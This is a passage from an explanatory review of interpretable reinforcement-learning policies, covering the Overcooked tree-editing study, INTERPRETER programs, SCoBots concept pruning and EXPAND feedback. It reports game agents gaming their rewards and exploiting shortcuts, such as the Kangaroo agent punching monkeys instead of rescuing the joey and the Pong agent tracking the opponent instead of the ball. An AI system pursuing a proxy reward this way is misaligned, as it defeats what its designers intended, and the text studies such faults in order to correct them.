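A user could reasonably give up 30 points to go from 1,024 leaves to 32. The filter would discard a tree with 126 leaves because it averaged only 163.5. These averages are unreliable, though, with a spread of 91 points either side for the 32-leaf tree and 150 for the 126-leaf tree, so which trees the user sees may depend on chance. Ringer and Tokic ran no user study, and they acknowledge that leaf count is only a stand-in for readability. A larger tree with clear tests can be easier to follow than a smaller one.

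Cutting the least visited nodes is risky when rare situations matter. For example, a driving tree might first test the brake lamps of the car ahead and, if they are dark, test the traffic light. In rush-hour traffic the agent never meets a red light with dark brake lamps, so the leaf for that case has no visits and is among the first to be removed. The reward check doesn't prevent this, because the algorithm reruns the tree in the same traffic. The pruned tree tests only the brake lamps and drives through red lights on an empty road. PASTEL's own search also tends to drop the traffic-light test whenever a user prefers fewer leaves, because the test adds a leaf without increasing the reward in rush-hour traffic.

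## Letting users rewrite the tree: the Overcooked study

A PASTEL user who dislikes both trees on offer can only pick the less bad one and hope the search finds something better. Users who can edit a tree can add a missing test themselves. Paleja, Munje and colleagues (2024) tested tree editing in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, a study of 50 people who played a cooperative cooking game with a computer partner. Ten of them could rewrite the partner's decision tree between rounds.

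Overcooked-AI is a game commonly used to test how well programs cooperate with people. Paleja and colleagues first looked at a published agent that another team had trained alongside human-like partners. The human player wanted to pass ingredients across a central counter, a better plan because it saves a lot of walking, but had no way to get it into the agent's policy. The agent stood still for about 80% of the remaining time, and the team scored 0. When the player instead followed the agent's own routine, in which the two cooks circle the kitchen separately, they scored 40.

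### The kitchens and the tree

Two cooks have 200 time steps to deliver as many soups as possible, and both get the same points. For each soup, they have to fetch ingredients, cook them in a pot, fetch a dish, fill it and deliver it. The study used two kitchens. In Forced Coordination, a barrier separates the cooks, so they have to hand things over. In Optional Collaboration, each cook can work alone, but a soup of onions and tomatoes earns 50 points while a single-ingredient soup earns only 30, and mixed soups are easier to make if the cooks share ingredients. Paleja and colleagues also made both players move simultaneously, so that a program could not raise the score just by acting faster.

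The computer partner's policy uses 13 yes/no features that describe what each cook is holding, the state of the pots and the objects on the counters. It chooses between macro-actions such as "get an onion", and a path planner works out the individual steps. A tree that had to choose every step would be much larger.

Paleja and colleagues call this policy an interpretable discrete control tree. Each node tests a single feature, and the tree stays hard throughout training, using the same technique as the 2022 driving trees. Unlike in the driving trees, each leaf holds a probability for every macro-action, so a leaf might choose "get an onion" 80% of the time and "get a dish" 20%. Trees with one fixed action per leaf might be easier to understand, but they performed worse in training. Paleja and colleagues trained the tree by reinforcement learning, with a second agent in the human's place.

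### Pruning 256 leaves to two or three

Small trees are easier to read but harder to train, because they may lack the capacity for a good policy. Paleja and colleagues therefore trained trees with 256 leaves and simplified them afterwards, using an algorithm they call contextual pruning. It starts at the root with the range of values each feature can take, here from 0 to 1, and works down the tree level by level. At each node it compares the cutoff with the values that are still possible there. For example, on the branch below the root where the agent is holding an onion, a later test for the onion can have only one result. The algorithm removes that test and the branch that no state can reach.

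Contextual pruning leaves the tree's action probabilities unchanged in every possible state. This makes it safer than the method of Ringer and Tokic, which removes branches that the agent rarely visits.

The resulting trees had two leaves for the first kitchen and three for the second. Of the 255 tests in a full 256-leaf tree, only one remained in the first kitchen's tree and two in the second's. Trees this small are easy to read, but their size also shows how little the agent had learned. In the first kitchen, its choice of action depended on just one of the 13 features.

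### What users could change

The editing interface displayed the tree after each round. Users could add or remove tests, change the feature in a test, and change the actions at the leaves and their probabilities. The tree could grow to a depth of four, which allows 15 tests and 16 leaves. Users had no time limit and saw the finished tree before playing with it.

In an invented example, the agent stands on the side of the barrier with the onions and dishes, and its tree has one test, whether it is holding an onion. If it is, it puts the onion on the counter for its partner. Otherwise, it gets an onion. The user notices that no dish arrives when a soup is ready, so they add a test to the "no" branch that makes the agent get a dish instead of an onion if a soup is ready.

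In the next round, the agent picks up a dish and then gets stuck. It is not holding an onion and the soup is still ready, so the tree selects "get a dish" again, and the agent never puts down the first one. The partner gets neither dishes nor onions. To fix this, the user has to add a test for whether the agent is already holding a dish and, if so, have it put the dish on the counter. The original tree did not need this test because the agent never picked up a dish.

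A sensible edit can take the agent into unfamiliar states for which nobody has written a rule. Ross and colleagues described a similar problem in imitation learners, whose mistakes can take them into unfamiliar states.

The starting trees had only one or two tests, so users had far more to write than to correct. Their task was therefore closer to programming than to reviewing a finished policy.

### Five groups of ten

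Paleja and colleagues randomly assigned ten people to each of five groups:

| Group | Partner's policy | Does the user see it? | What happens between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | Tree | Yes | The user can rewrite the tree |
| Retraining | Same starting tree | Yes | The program retrains the tree for five minutes |
| Viewing | Same tree | Yes | The tree stays the same |
| Hidden tree | Same tree | No | The tree stays the same |
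| Network | Neural network | No | The network stays the same |

In the retraining group, the program used the latest rounds to update a model of how the user plays, then trained the tree to cooperate with that model. Five minutes is very little time for reinforcement learning, so the program kept the old tree if the new one did worse in simulation. The network had trained with a population of 96 partner policies of varying skill, a method called fictitious co-play.

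Everyone played four rounds in each kitchen, in random order, and aimed for the highest possible score in the last round. Sessions averaged about 71 minutes. Before the sessions, Paleja and colleagues had measured how the trained policies scored with simulated partners. For the second kitchen, they also wrote two simple strategies by hand.

| Policy | Forced Coordination | Optional Collaboration |
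|---|---|---|
| Tree | 315 | 171 |
| Neural network | 403 | 295 |
| Hand-written, each cook works alone | – | 306 |
| Hand-written, cooks share ingredients | – | 408 |

The network started well ahead of the tree in both kitchens. But in the second kitchen, even the network scored slightly less than two programs that ignored each other. Paleja and colleagues suspect that the training population caused this. About a third of its members acted at random, so a policy could do well by learning to work without its partner.

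### What editing achieved

The main analysis used each participant's best score from the four rounds. In the first kitchen, the network group did significantly better than all four tree groups, and the editors did not measurably outperform the other tree groups. The editors may even have done worst, since their comparison with the network group gave a p-value below 0.001, while the hidden-tree group's was only below 0.05. Because the groups were equal in size, a lower p-value in this test means a larger gap in average rank. However, several editors beat the network group's maximum in the last two rounds.

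The editors' scores in this kitchen also fell after the first round and later rose again. Paleja and colleagues compare this to a theory of human teams, in which performance drops while members learn to cooperate. A simpler explanation is that people's first edits damaged a tree that had worked reasonably well, as in the dish example.

Editing did better in the second kitchen:

| Comparison in Optional Collaboration | Best of four rounds | Last round |
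|---|---|---|
| Network better than retraining, viewing and hidden tree | Yes (p < 0.001 for each) | Yes (p < 0.01 for each) |
| Editing better than viewing | Yes (p < 0.05) | Yes |
| Editing better than retraining and hidden tree | Yes (p < 0.05 for each) | Not significant |
| Network different from editing | Not significant | Not significant |

The last round is the fairer measure, because participants had been told to maximise that score. Taking the best of four rounds also favours groups with more variable scores, and playing with a different tree each time probably makes scores more variable. On last-round scores, the editing group beat only the viewing group. It is odd that it did not also beat the hidden-tree group, which had the same partner as the viewing group. With ten people per group, chance could easily produce such a pattern. Two groups of this size have to differ by about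 1.3 standard deviations for an ordinary test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Scores also rose significantly from the first round to the last, but only in the second kitchen and only in the editing and retraining groups. Nobody came close to the 408 points that the hand-written cooperative strategy scored.

People who could read the tree after every round but not change it scored about as well as people who never saw it, with no measurable difference between the groups. This result does not support the idea that people cooperate better with a partner they understand. However, the tree had only two or three leaves, so perhaps people could understand the partner just by playing with it. If so, a more complex policy might give a different result.

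### The effect of editing and the effect of a weak start

The network and the edited tree differed in architecture, training method and starting performance as well as in whether users could change them, so the network's scores don't show that editing is less useful than good training. Paleja and colleagues name the network's higher starting performance as a confound. In the second kitchen, the network started 124 points ahead, which is worth more than two mixed soups.

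The comparison with the viewing group best isolates the effect of editing, because both groups started with the same tree and saw it after every round, but only one could change it. Editing helped in the second kitchen but not in the first. One plausible reason is that the second tree had more room for improvement, since it scored only 171 and a simple cooperative program could score 408. The editors may also have gained from the extra time they spent thinking about the game.

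By the end, the editors' scores in the second kitchen were not detectably different from the network group's. That is encouraging for a policy that began so far behind, but ten people per group are too few to show that the two were equal. The study also doesn't show whether people could improve a tree that was already as good as the network. They would have fewer obvious faults to fix and could more easily make the tree worse. Testing this would require a stronger initial tree, which is why Paleja and colleagues' first recommendation is to develop better training methods for trees.

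Editing and retraining both change the policy in response to the user, but retraining uses only the person's behaviour and leaves the choice of rules to the algorithm. In the second kitchen, the editors' best scores were higher than those achieved with retraining. However, five minutes of training is a weak baseline, and the advantage was not significant in the last round.

### Who could use the editor

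Users gave the interface an average usability score of 58.25, with a standard deviation of 27.61. Some rated it above 75, which Paleja and colleagues count as good, and others below 35, which they count as poor, so the average does not represent most users well.

In the second kitchen, people more familiar with decision trees improved more over the rounds and scored higher in the last round, whereas experience with video games had no significant effect. The last-round analysis covered all five groups, including two that never saw a tree, so it doesn't establish that editing requires knowledge of trees. Familiarity with trees may partly reflect an engineering education or a systematic approach to the game.

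The participants were a favourable sample. Paleja and colleagues point out that all of them had some college education, most of the students were in engineering, and nobody was older than 32. They also expect harder tasks to need larger trees, which users will need more time to understand.

In the second kitchen, editors also found the cooperation more fluent than the retraining and hidden-tree groups did, but their ratings did not differ significantly from the network group's. People generally gave better ratings to partners that scored better, so these ratings provide little evidence about whether users valued control over the rules for its own sake.

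### INTERPRETER: policies as editable programs

The Overcooked trees were small because their features and actions were convenient. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* introduces INTERPRETER, a distillation method for harder tasks, including Atari games and simulated robots. It turns a neural policy into a short Python program of nested if-else statements, which a programmer can edit. For the Atari games, the program receives the coordinates of on-screen objects instead of pixels.

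INTERPRETER follows the same loop as DAgger and VIPER. It fits ten trees in succession, adding 10,000 steps of experience each time, and keeps the best. Its main innovation is allowing oblique tests in the trees. An oblique test compares the difference between two features, rather than a single feature, with a cutoff, for example to check whether the ball is above the paddle.

In Pong, one oblique test can replace a long series of ordinary ones. Suppose the ball and the paddle can each be at any height between 0 and 1, with all combinations equally likely. The oblique test "ball minus paddle is greater than 0" always identifies the higher one. To approximate it with ordinary tests, one could divide the paddle's range into five strips and give each strip its own cutoff for the ball. That takes nine tests and gets 5% of the combinations wrong. Reducing the error to 1% takes 25 strips and 49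 tests. In the Atari experiments, no tree without oblique tests came close to the neural network's score, even with many nodes.

The drawback is the number of possible tests. Seaquest, a submarine game, has 172 features, which form 14,706 pairs. INTERPRETER first masks features that stay constant, such as the paddles' horizontal positions in Pong. In Seaquest this leaves 54 features and 1,431 pairs. Masking improved the results substantially, partly because without it the algorithm ran out of memory in some games, and the researchers counted those runs as random play.

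The size that a program needs depends on the task:

- With 16 nodes, programs could outperform the neural network on classic control problems and on three Atari games, including Pong.
- With 64 nodes, they matched or beat the network on six of the eight Atari games. Tennis remained out of reach.
- Among the simulated robots, programs matched the network on two tasks but could not control two walking and hopping robots.

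The experiments also cast doubt on VIPER's advantage over DAgger in tree size, because the two sampling methods did equally well in INTERPRETER for a given number of nodes. The researchers suggest that possible reasons include inaccurate Q-values, the oblique tests, and limiting the number of leaves instead of the depth.

Oblique tests are easy to read when both features are positions, but harder when the features have different units. In one of the paper's examples, the researchers distilled an expert's rule for fertilising maize into a program. The rule applies 27 units of fertiliser 39 days after sowing, 35 units at 45 days and 54 units at 80 days. The program reproduced the expert's actions with 100% accuracy, but it used tests such as whether nitrogen minus days since planting is below −17.5. An agricultural expert confirmed that the features it relies on make sense.

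In the simulation, the program therefore makes the same decisions as the expert but computes them differently. A farmer who wanted to move the second application from day 45 to day 50 would not find the number 45 anywhere in the code. In a season with unusual nitrogen levels, the program might also depart from the expert's schedule. A short, readable and accurate policy can still be awkward to edit if its tests are not the ones people would use.

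### Three expert edits

The researchers demonstrated editing on three Atari games, acting as the experts themselves.

The goal in Seaquest's manual is to rescue as many divers as possible, but according to the paper the game gives the agent no reward for this. The agent learned to shoot enemies but did not bring the divers it collected to the surface. The researchers added one rule at the top of a 32-node program, which sends the submarine up whenever a diver's coordinate is above zero. The share of games in which the agent saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. The edit corrected the agent's goal as well as its logic, which more training on the same reward would not have done.

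But because the new rule comes first, it overrides every other rule whenever it applies, including any that avoid or attack enemies. Saving one diver is also a much lower standard than saving as many as possible, and an agent that heads for the surface after saving the first may not collect many more.

The Pong program had learned to use the opponent's height in one of its six tests, although the ball's height is what matters. The two are 99.9% correlated in normal play. The researchers replaced the opponent with the ball in that test. The edited program played the normal game as well as before and, unlike the original, kept its performance in a version where the opponent stops moving after returning the ball. Like replacing the brake-lamp test with a traffic-light test, this repair changes almost no decisions in the states that occurred in training, but it changes decisions elsewhere.

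One program was not enough for Tennis, so the researchers distilled two 32-node programs, one for each side of the net, and wrote a test that chooses between them. Together, the two did better than a single program of 32 or 64 nodes. The humans contributed an idea about how to divide the problem, which is hard to convey by comparing clips.

In all three games, the editors already knew what was wrong. The researchers also asked 19 machine learning practitioners to rate Pong policies produced by four methods, and INTERPRETER received the highest ratings for interpretability and trust. But these ratings don't show that the practitioners could have found the faulty test. The researchers also acknowledge that they still need to study people from outside the field.

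### What an edit conveys and what it can break

An edit gives much more information than a comparison. In the dish example, the user chose one of two leaves, one of 13 features for the new test, and an action for each of the two resulting leaves. If there are eight macro-actions, that makes 1,664 possible edits. Each comparison of two trees can at best halve the number of possibilities, so singling out one edit would take at least 11 comparisons.

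The person has to supply that information, though. Someone choosing between two clips or trees only has to recognise the better one, while an editor has to notice a fault, find the rule responsible, think of a better rule and express it in the available features. If the policy has no feature for brake lamps or traffic lights, an editor can't write a rule about them.

A wrong answer in PASTEL shifts the estimated weights only a little and can be corrected by later answers, but a wrong edit to the tree takes full effect in the next round and can affect far more situations than the user had in mind. The 13 yes/no features of Overcooked-AI have 8,192 combinations, although many are impossible, such as a cook holding an onion and a dish at once. The rule "if a soup is ready, get a dish" applies to a quarter of the combinations. The user was thinking only of an agent with empty hands, and a round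 of 200 steps can show only a small part of the other situations the rule covers.

A program could catch many such errors. Paleja and colleagues suggest checking edits for logical inconsistencies and simulating the edited tree before the next round. With so few features, a program could also list every combination of feature values for which the new tree acts differently from the old one. An entry such as "holding a dish, soup ready: get a dish" would have exposed the problem. Bastani and colleagues used a stricter check, verifying their repaired Pong tree with a theorem prover. For larger policies, a list of changes would be too long to read, and somebody would have to decide which ones matter.

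Another option is to automate the editing. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an Overcooked-AI system whose policy consists of two readable trees, one for inferring what the teammate is doing and one for choosing the agent's own action. In one example, an automated summariser found a branch that made the agent pick up a dish too early, while the pots still needed ingredients, and the system generated several candidate revisions. This automates the most skilled part of the work, but the revisions are not human feedback. A person could provide that feedback by comparing the old branch with the new one and choosing which to keep, which is easier than writing a branch from scratch.

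## Removing concepts a policy should not use: the Pong case

When researchers edited INTERPRETER's Pong program, they already knew which test was wrong. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) discovered this fault by reading a policy built from named concepts. They removed the opponent from the policy's input and trained the policy without it, rather than rewriting a test.

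### A good score with the wrong cue

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles that move up and down. The game controls the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball's height with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues ran a random player for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent every ten frames. The two heights had a correlation of 99.6%, so an agent can put its paddle in the right place by watching the opponent instead of the ball.

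In this invented example, one policy moves its paddle towards the ball's height and another towards the opponent's:

| Situation | Ball | Opponent | Own paddle | Ball-follower | Opponent-follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 130 | 128 | 90 | Up | Up |
| Opponent stands still | 130 | 50 | 90 | Up | Down |
| Opponent hidden | 130 | Unknown | 90 | Up | Nothing to go on |

In the ordinary game the two policies nearly always make the same decision, so their scores hardly differ.

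Importance maps didn't reveal the problem either. These maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. For neural Pong agents, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which a competent human player would also watch. But the maps don't show how a policy uses each object. A policy could use the ball only to judge when it will arrive, and judge its height from the opponent's paddle, and the map would still highlight all three objects.

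Delfosse and colleagues noticed the problem in a decision tree, where the path for one game state depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles. This led them to examine how the opponent moves, and they found the correlation. They suggest that the agents relied on the opponent because the ball sometimes flickers, which makes the opponent's paddle a steadier signal.

### Hiding or freezing the opponent

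To check, they made a version called NoEnemy, in which the opponent is invisible but still plays. Concept-based agents trained on the ordinary game did no better there than random play, and neither did neural agents trained on its pixels with two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN.

A collapse like this doesn't prove that a neural agent used a shortcut, because the agent has never seen a screen without an opponent and may fail just because the input is unfamiliar. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, found that a PPO agent's score in the game Breakout fell from 391 to 4 when they coloured the paddle and ball red. The evidence for a shortcut in Pong is stronger because the tree contained a test on the opponent's paddle.

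Another version, LazyEnemy, keeps the opponent on the screen but freezes it whenever the ball moves towards the agent. Blüml and colleagues used it to test six neural agents trained on the ordinary game. The score is the agent's points minus the opponent's and ranges from −21 to 21.

| Training algorithm | Ordinary Pong | LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
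| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Five agents went from winning to losing heavily. IMPALA's confidence intervals for the two versions overlap, so it may not have got worse. Training a neural network on ordinary Pong evidently doesn't always make it depend on the opponent.

Blüml and colleagues also recruited about 130 people to check that their modifications don't make the games harder. Each person practised one of 15 games, then played the ordinary version followed by the modified one. Average scores were higher on the modified version in 13 games, including Pong. Practice may explain part of the increase, but people coped with Pong's frozen opponent.

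Both studies modify the game to break the suspected correlation and check whether the score falls, a method that works for any policy, readable or not. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced 50 such modifications for 16 Atari games, and the collection had grown to more than 220 by 2025, but someone still has to think of the right modification.

### From image to action in SCoBots

Delfosse and colleagues call their policies Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots. Concept bottlenecks came from image classification, where the concepts usually describe one object at a time, such as the colour of a bird's wing. In most games, what matters is how objects relate to each other, so SCoBots have a separate bottleneck for relations. They choose an action in these steps:

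1. An object extractor turns the image into a list of objects. Each has properties such as its type, current and previous position, size and colour.
2. A relation extractor applies a fixed set of functions to the objects. These calculate, for example, the vertical distance between two objects, an object's speed, or the point where one object will cross another's path.
3. An action selector chooses an action from these values. It starts as a small neural network with two layers of 64 units, which PPO trains on the game's reward.
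4. After training, a rule-extraction algorithm distils this network into a decision tree.

With $\Omega$ for the objects and $\Gamma$ for the relations, the policy is a chain:

$$s \rightarrow \Omega \rightarrow \Gamma \rightarrow a$$

The action selector can also receive object properties directly, such as the ball's height. It never receives the image, so each of its inputs has a name. In a skiing game, for instance, a decision tree steered right because the skier was more than 15 pixels horizontally from the left flag.

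People write the relation functions and training does not change them, so their meaning stays fixed. A neural network, by contrast, could learn to store anything in a unit labelled "distance".

### Pruning concepts and adding rewards

Delfosse and colleagues propose two ways for an expert to guide a SCoBot. Concept pruning removes things the policy doesn't need:

- an object or a property, such as the score display or the colour values in Pong
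- a relation function, such as the one that names an object's colour
- a relation between two particular objects, such as the vertical distance between the paddles
- an action that has no useful effect in the game.

The alternative is to add a reward, which is a weighted sum of concepts:

$$R^{\text{exp}} = \sum_{g \in \Gamma} \alpha_g\, g$$

Each weight $\alpha_g$ sets how much the agent gains or loses per unit of the concept $g$. To keep the paddle near the ball, an expert could give a negative weight to the vertical distance between them. If the weight is −0.01 and the distance is 40 pixels, the agent loses 0.4 at every step. Over an early Pong rally of about 60 steps, the loss adds up to 24, while winning the point earns only 1. A weight of −0.0001 would reduce the loss to 0.24 and leave winning as the main goal. People can read this reward, but they still have to work out what its weights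 imply.

In Pong, the distance reward made learning faster. A random player needed about 2,200 steps on average to win a point, and an agent starting to learn with the extra reward needed about 820. Delfosse and colleagues also observed that agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent. Unlike pruning, the reward can't guarantee this, because an agent that follows the opponent also stays close to the ball and collects nearly the same reward.

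### What pruning changes in Pong

Delfosse and colleagues use the vertical distance between the paddles as their example of a relation to prune. Pruning that relation alone would not be enough, because a policy that still received the height of each paddle could subtract one from the other to recover the distance. In the experiment they therefore removed the opponent from the list of objects, along with all its properties and relations. This left only one of the original three pairs of objects, the agent's own paddle and the ball.

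Any two states that differ only in the opponent's position now give the action selector identical inputs, so it responds to both in the same way. This holds for both the neural network and the tree distilled from it.

The pruned agents averaged 17.5 points in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for the unpruned ones. Unlike the unpruned agents, they could also play NoEnemy. Pruning therefore changed how the policy computes its decisions and what it does in unfamiliar states, but barely changed its score in ordinary Pong.

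The opponent's position can still be useful in Pong. A shot from the edge of the paddle is hard to return, and a player who can see the opponent can aim away from it. The pruned agent can't do this. Its score suggests that this doesn't matter against the built-in opponent, but it might against a better one. The correction in INTERPRETER is narrower. It replaces the opponent in a single test within the program, so the rest of the program can still use the opponent's position.

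### Results on nine games

Delfosse and colleagues trained deep agents, unguided SCoBots and guided SCoBots on nine Atari games. Each agent trained for 20 million frames, with three random seeds. The deep agents learned from pixels with PPO. The guided SCoBots had a pruned set of concepts and, in some games, an extra reward.

| Game | Random play | Human | Deep agent | Unguided SCoBot | Guided SCoBot |
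|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 |
| Bowling | 23.1 | 160.7 | 102.2 | 106.6 | 137.4 |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 4.3 | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 |
| Kangaroo | 52 | 3,035 | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 20,182 | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,336 | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 |
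| Tennis | −23.8 | −8.3 | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

Despite their bottlenecks, SCoBots matched the deep agents, but those agents had little training. PPO agents that Blüml and colleagues trained for 200 million frames under similar conditions scored 13,525 on Kangaroo and 8,588 on Asterix. SCoBots' results support the claim that they learn well from limited experience, but don't show that they would still match deep agents with longer training.

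Guidance helped most in Kangaroo, Seaquest and Skiing, but it made the agents clearly worse in Boxing. This may be because the researchers had pruned past positions, speed and velocity, which left the policy with the other boxer's current position but not their direction of movement. People can easily remove something the policy needs, even when they know the game well.

### Kangaroo and Skiing

In Kangaroo, the game's reward was at fault. The manual's goal is for a mother kangaroo to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but she earns more points by staying at the bottom and punching monkeys. Blüml and colleagues showed how narrow the resulting behaviour is by removing the monkeys and the coconuts they throw, so that the mother could walk safely to her joey. The PPO agent's score fell from 13,525 to 0, and none of the other five neural agents scored above 81.

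Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress towards the joey. The agent gains reward for moving up and for moving left or right, depending on the floor. It loses the same amount for moving backwards, so it gains nothing by walking back and forth on one floor. With this reward, SCoBots completed the level far more often than without it. However, the researchers had also removed ten of the 18 actions, including all eight that combine a punch with a movement, so the improvement may not be due to the reward alone.

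In Skiing, the agent has to pass between pairs of flags but is rewarded for doing so only at the end of the run. Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward for approaching the flags, but the agent learned to stop between them. They then added a reward for speed, and the guided agents came close to human scores. Every term in the first reward was readable and sensible, and the researchers saw what was missing only when they watched the agent.

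### What the guidance assumed

The researchers provided all the guidance, without outside participants, and call it simulated expert feedback. They pruned the concepts they considered unimportant and wrote the rewards. For Pong, they knew the fault before they chose what to prune. Someone else reading the same tree might approve of a test on the opponent's paddle, since opponents usually matter in a ball game. That reader would need to know how this opponent moves to recognise the shortcut.

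Pruning one shortcut also doesn't stop a policy from learning others. If tree B in the driving example can't use brake lamps, further training in rush-hour traffic could lead it to test whether the car ahead is slowing down, which predicts a red light almost as well. Barring brake lamps would also remove a legitimate reason to stop at a green light.

The 2025 tests by Blüml and colleagues confirm that readable concepts are not enough. Across 17 games with modified versions, SCoBots' scores fell by about 20% on average, the smallest drop of any agent tested. Changing the colours of objects hardly affected them. But their scores fell by 30% or more in six games from a set of 15 modified ones, mostly where the modification changed how the game works.

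SCoBots also depend on what their designers put into the bottleneck. A list of objects and distances, for example, doesn't describe the walls of the maze that the player moves through in the game MsPacman. Delfosse and colleagues did not test such games and acknowledge this limitation. They also assumed that object extraction works, since their agents got object positions from OCAtari, a tool that reads them from the game's memory. A robot or a car has no such source.

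### The cost of concept labels: LICORICE

When a program can't look up the concepts, a neural network has to learn to predict them from images, and somebody has to label those images with the correct values. Training earlier concept-based policies required labels for every state the agent met, often millions of them. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) presents a training method that needs only a few thousand.

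The policy has a concept network, which predicts concepts from an image, and a decision network, which chooses an action from the concepts. LICORICE divides the label budget equally over several rounds. Each round works as follows:

1. Run the current policy and keep a random sample of the states it visits. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so labelling all of them would waste effort.
2. Train several copies of the concept network on the labels collected so far, and find the states on which they disagree most.
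3. Ask for the correct concepts in those states.
4. Train the concept network on all the labels, then freeze it while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the decision network.

For concepts with separate categories, disagreement is the share of copies whose prediction differs from the most common one. If three of five copies predict that the ball is above the paddle and two predict that it is level with the paddle, the disagreement is 0.4. If all five predictions match, the disagreement is 0, and there is little to gain from requesting a label for that state.

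Spreading the labels over several rounds matters because the agent visits different states as it improves. Early in training, it rarely sees long rallies, so labels collected only then would cover few of them.

Ye and colleagues report that LICORICE needed at most 500 labels in each of three simpler environments and at most 5,000 in Boxing and Pong, without any loss of performance. The labels came from the software or, in separate experiments, from the AI model GPT-4o, rather than from people. GPT-4o labelled some environments well and others poorly. In Pong, each label covers seven concepts, so 5,000 labels contain 35,000 values. At five seconds per value, a person would need about 49 hours. Most people also couldn't read exact positions and speeds off a screen, as a program can.

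Learned concepts could also bring the Pong shortcut back. In ordinary play, a network trained to predict the ball's height could estimate it closely from the opponent's paddle, especially when the ball flickers. An expert could then remove every concept that mentions the opponent, and the policy would still follow the opponent through the value labelled "ball height". SCoBots avoid this only because they read the ball's position from the game's memory. Anyone using a learned bottleneck would have to test the concepts directly in a version of Pong such as LazyEnemy.

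### Choosing concepts by comparison

Pruning requires a person to name the concept that the policy should not use. They might find it easier to watch clips of two policies, one trained with the opponent among its concepts and one without, and pick the one they prefer. Both policies play well in ordinary Pong, so clips from that game wouldn't help. The choice would be obvious in clips from LazyEnemy, but whoever designed LazyEnemy already knew to check whether a policy relied on the opponent.

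The comparison could instead show each policy's reason for the same decision. One policy might move up because the opponent's paddle is higher than its own, and the other because the ball is higher. PASTEL could learn from the person's choice if it had a yes/no attribute for whether a policy uses each concept. If the policies differ only in whether they use the opponent, the choice changes only that attribute's weight. After several choices against using the opponent, the algorithm could remove the opponent from the input.

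Testing a concept this way requires training a policy without it. In Pong, training one SCoBot took about six to eight hours. SCoBots have 13 kinds of properties and relations, so testing them one at a time would take roughly four days. A single weight per concept also can't express a preference that the policy use the opponent to aim but not to find the ball.

Delfosse and colleagues did not test comparisons of this kind. PASTEL's cart-pole experiment comes closest because one of its four attributes was whether a tree tests a particular feature, but it used simulated users.

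## Asking people why: feedback on relevant features and moments

People who can't read a policy's concepts may still be able to explain their judgement of what it did. For example, a driving instructor can approve of a learner's braking and say it was right because the light was red. Several training methods collect such reasons along with ordinary feedback. Depending on the method, people mark the part of the image that mattered or the moments that decided a preference, or they say which features they were comparing.

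### Marking what matters in the image

*Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method called EXPAND. A trainer watches a recording of the agent, labels its actions good or bad, and draws boxes around the parts of the screen that matter for each decision. The agent learns from this feedback and from the game's reward.

The agent is a deep Q-network, which takes the action with the highest Q-value, its estimate of the return. The feedback changes these values directly. If the trainer calls an action good, the loss is the amount by which it falls short of the highest value:

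$$L_{\text{good}} = \max_{a'} Q(s,a') - Q(s,a)$$

If the trainer calls an action bad and it currently has the highest value, training pushes it at least 0.05 below the best alternative:

$$L_{\text{bad}} = Q(s,a) - \left(\max_{a' \neq a} Q(s,a') - 0.05\right)$$

To use the boxes, the algorithm makes five copies of the state and blurs everything outside the boxes, by a different amount in each copy. It applies the trainer's label to the copies as well as the original. It also adds an invariance loss, which penalises any change in the values between the original and the copies:

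$$L_I = \frac{1}{g}\sum_{i=1}^{g} \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a} \left|Q(s,a) - Q(f_i(s),a)\right|$$

Here $f_i(s)$ is a blurred copy, $g$ is the number of copies and $|A|$ is the number of actions. The invariance loss has a weight of 0.1 and the loss from the labels has a weight of 1.

Suppose a network has learned to drive in the rush-hour traffic of the earlier example, and it brakes at red lights because the brake lamps ahead are lit. The trainer approves of the braking and marks only the traffic light. One blurred copy might give these values:

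| Action | Original | Brake lamps blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Drive on | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the original, braking already has the highest value, so the label adds no loss. In the copy, driving on has a value 0.2 higher than braking, so the label adds a loss of 0.2. The two values change by 0.15 on average between the original and the copy, which adds another 0.015. Training can reduce both losses by making the values depend on the traffic light instead of the lamps. Comparisons of rush-hour clips could not tell trees A and B apart, but this feedback can, as long as the trainer marks the right object and the blur hides the other one.

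### What the marks added

In most of the experiments, the trainer was a program that used trained networks to judge the actions and hand-written rules to draw the boxes. The main comparison was with an agent that received the same kind of labels without marks. In Pong and in a simple taxi game, the agent with marks learned a near-optimal policy from about 35% less experience and feedback. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the marks made no difference.

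Blurring alone did not produce the benefit. When Guan and colleagues blurred whole images, the agents did no better and sometimes did worse. The researchers also trained an agent to make its importance map match the boxes, but it did not learn a usable policy in any of the five tasks.

Three graduate students then trained agents to overtake cars in the racing game Enduro. An object detector outlined the cars and lanes, so the students only had to deselect the irrelevant ones. In 30 minutes they provided an average of 2,026 labels with marks and 2,405 without, but the agents trained with marks did significantly better. These totals, more than one label per second, probably count every frame that a label covered, since the software applied each label to almost two seconds of play.

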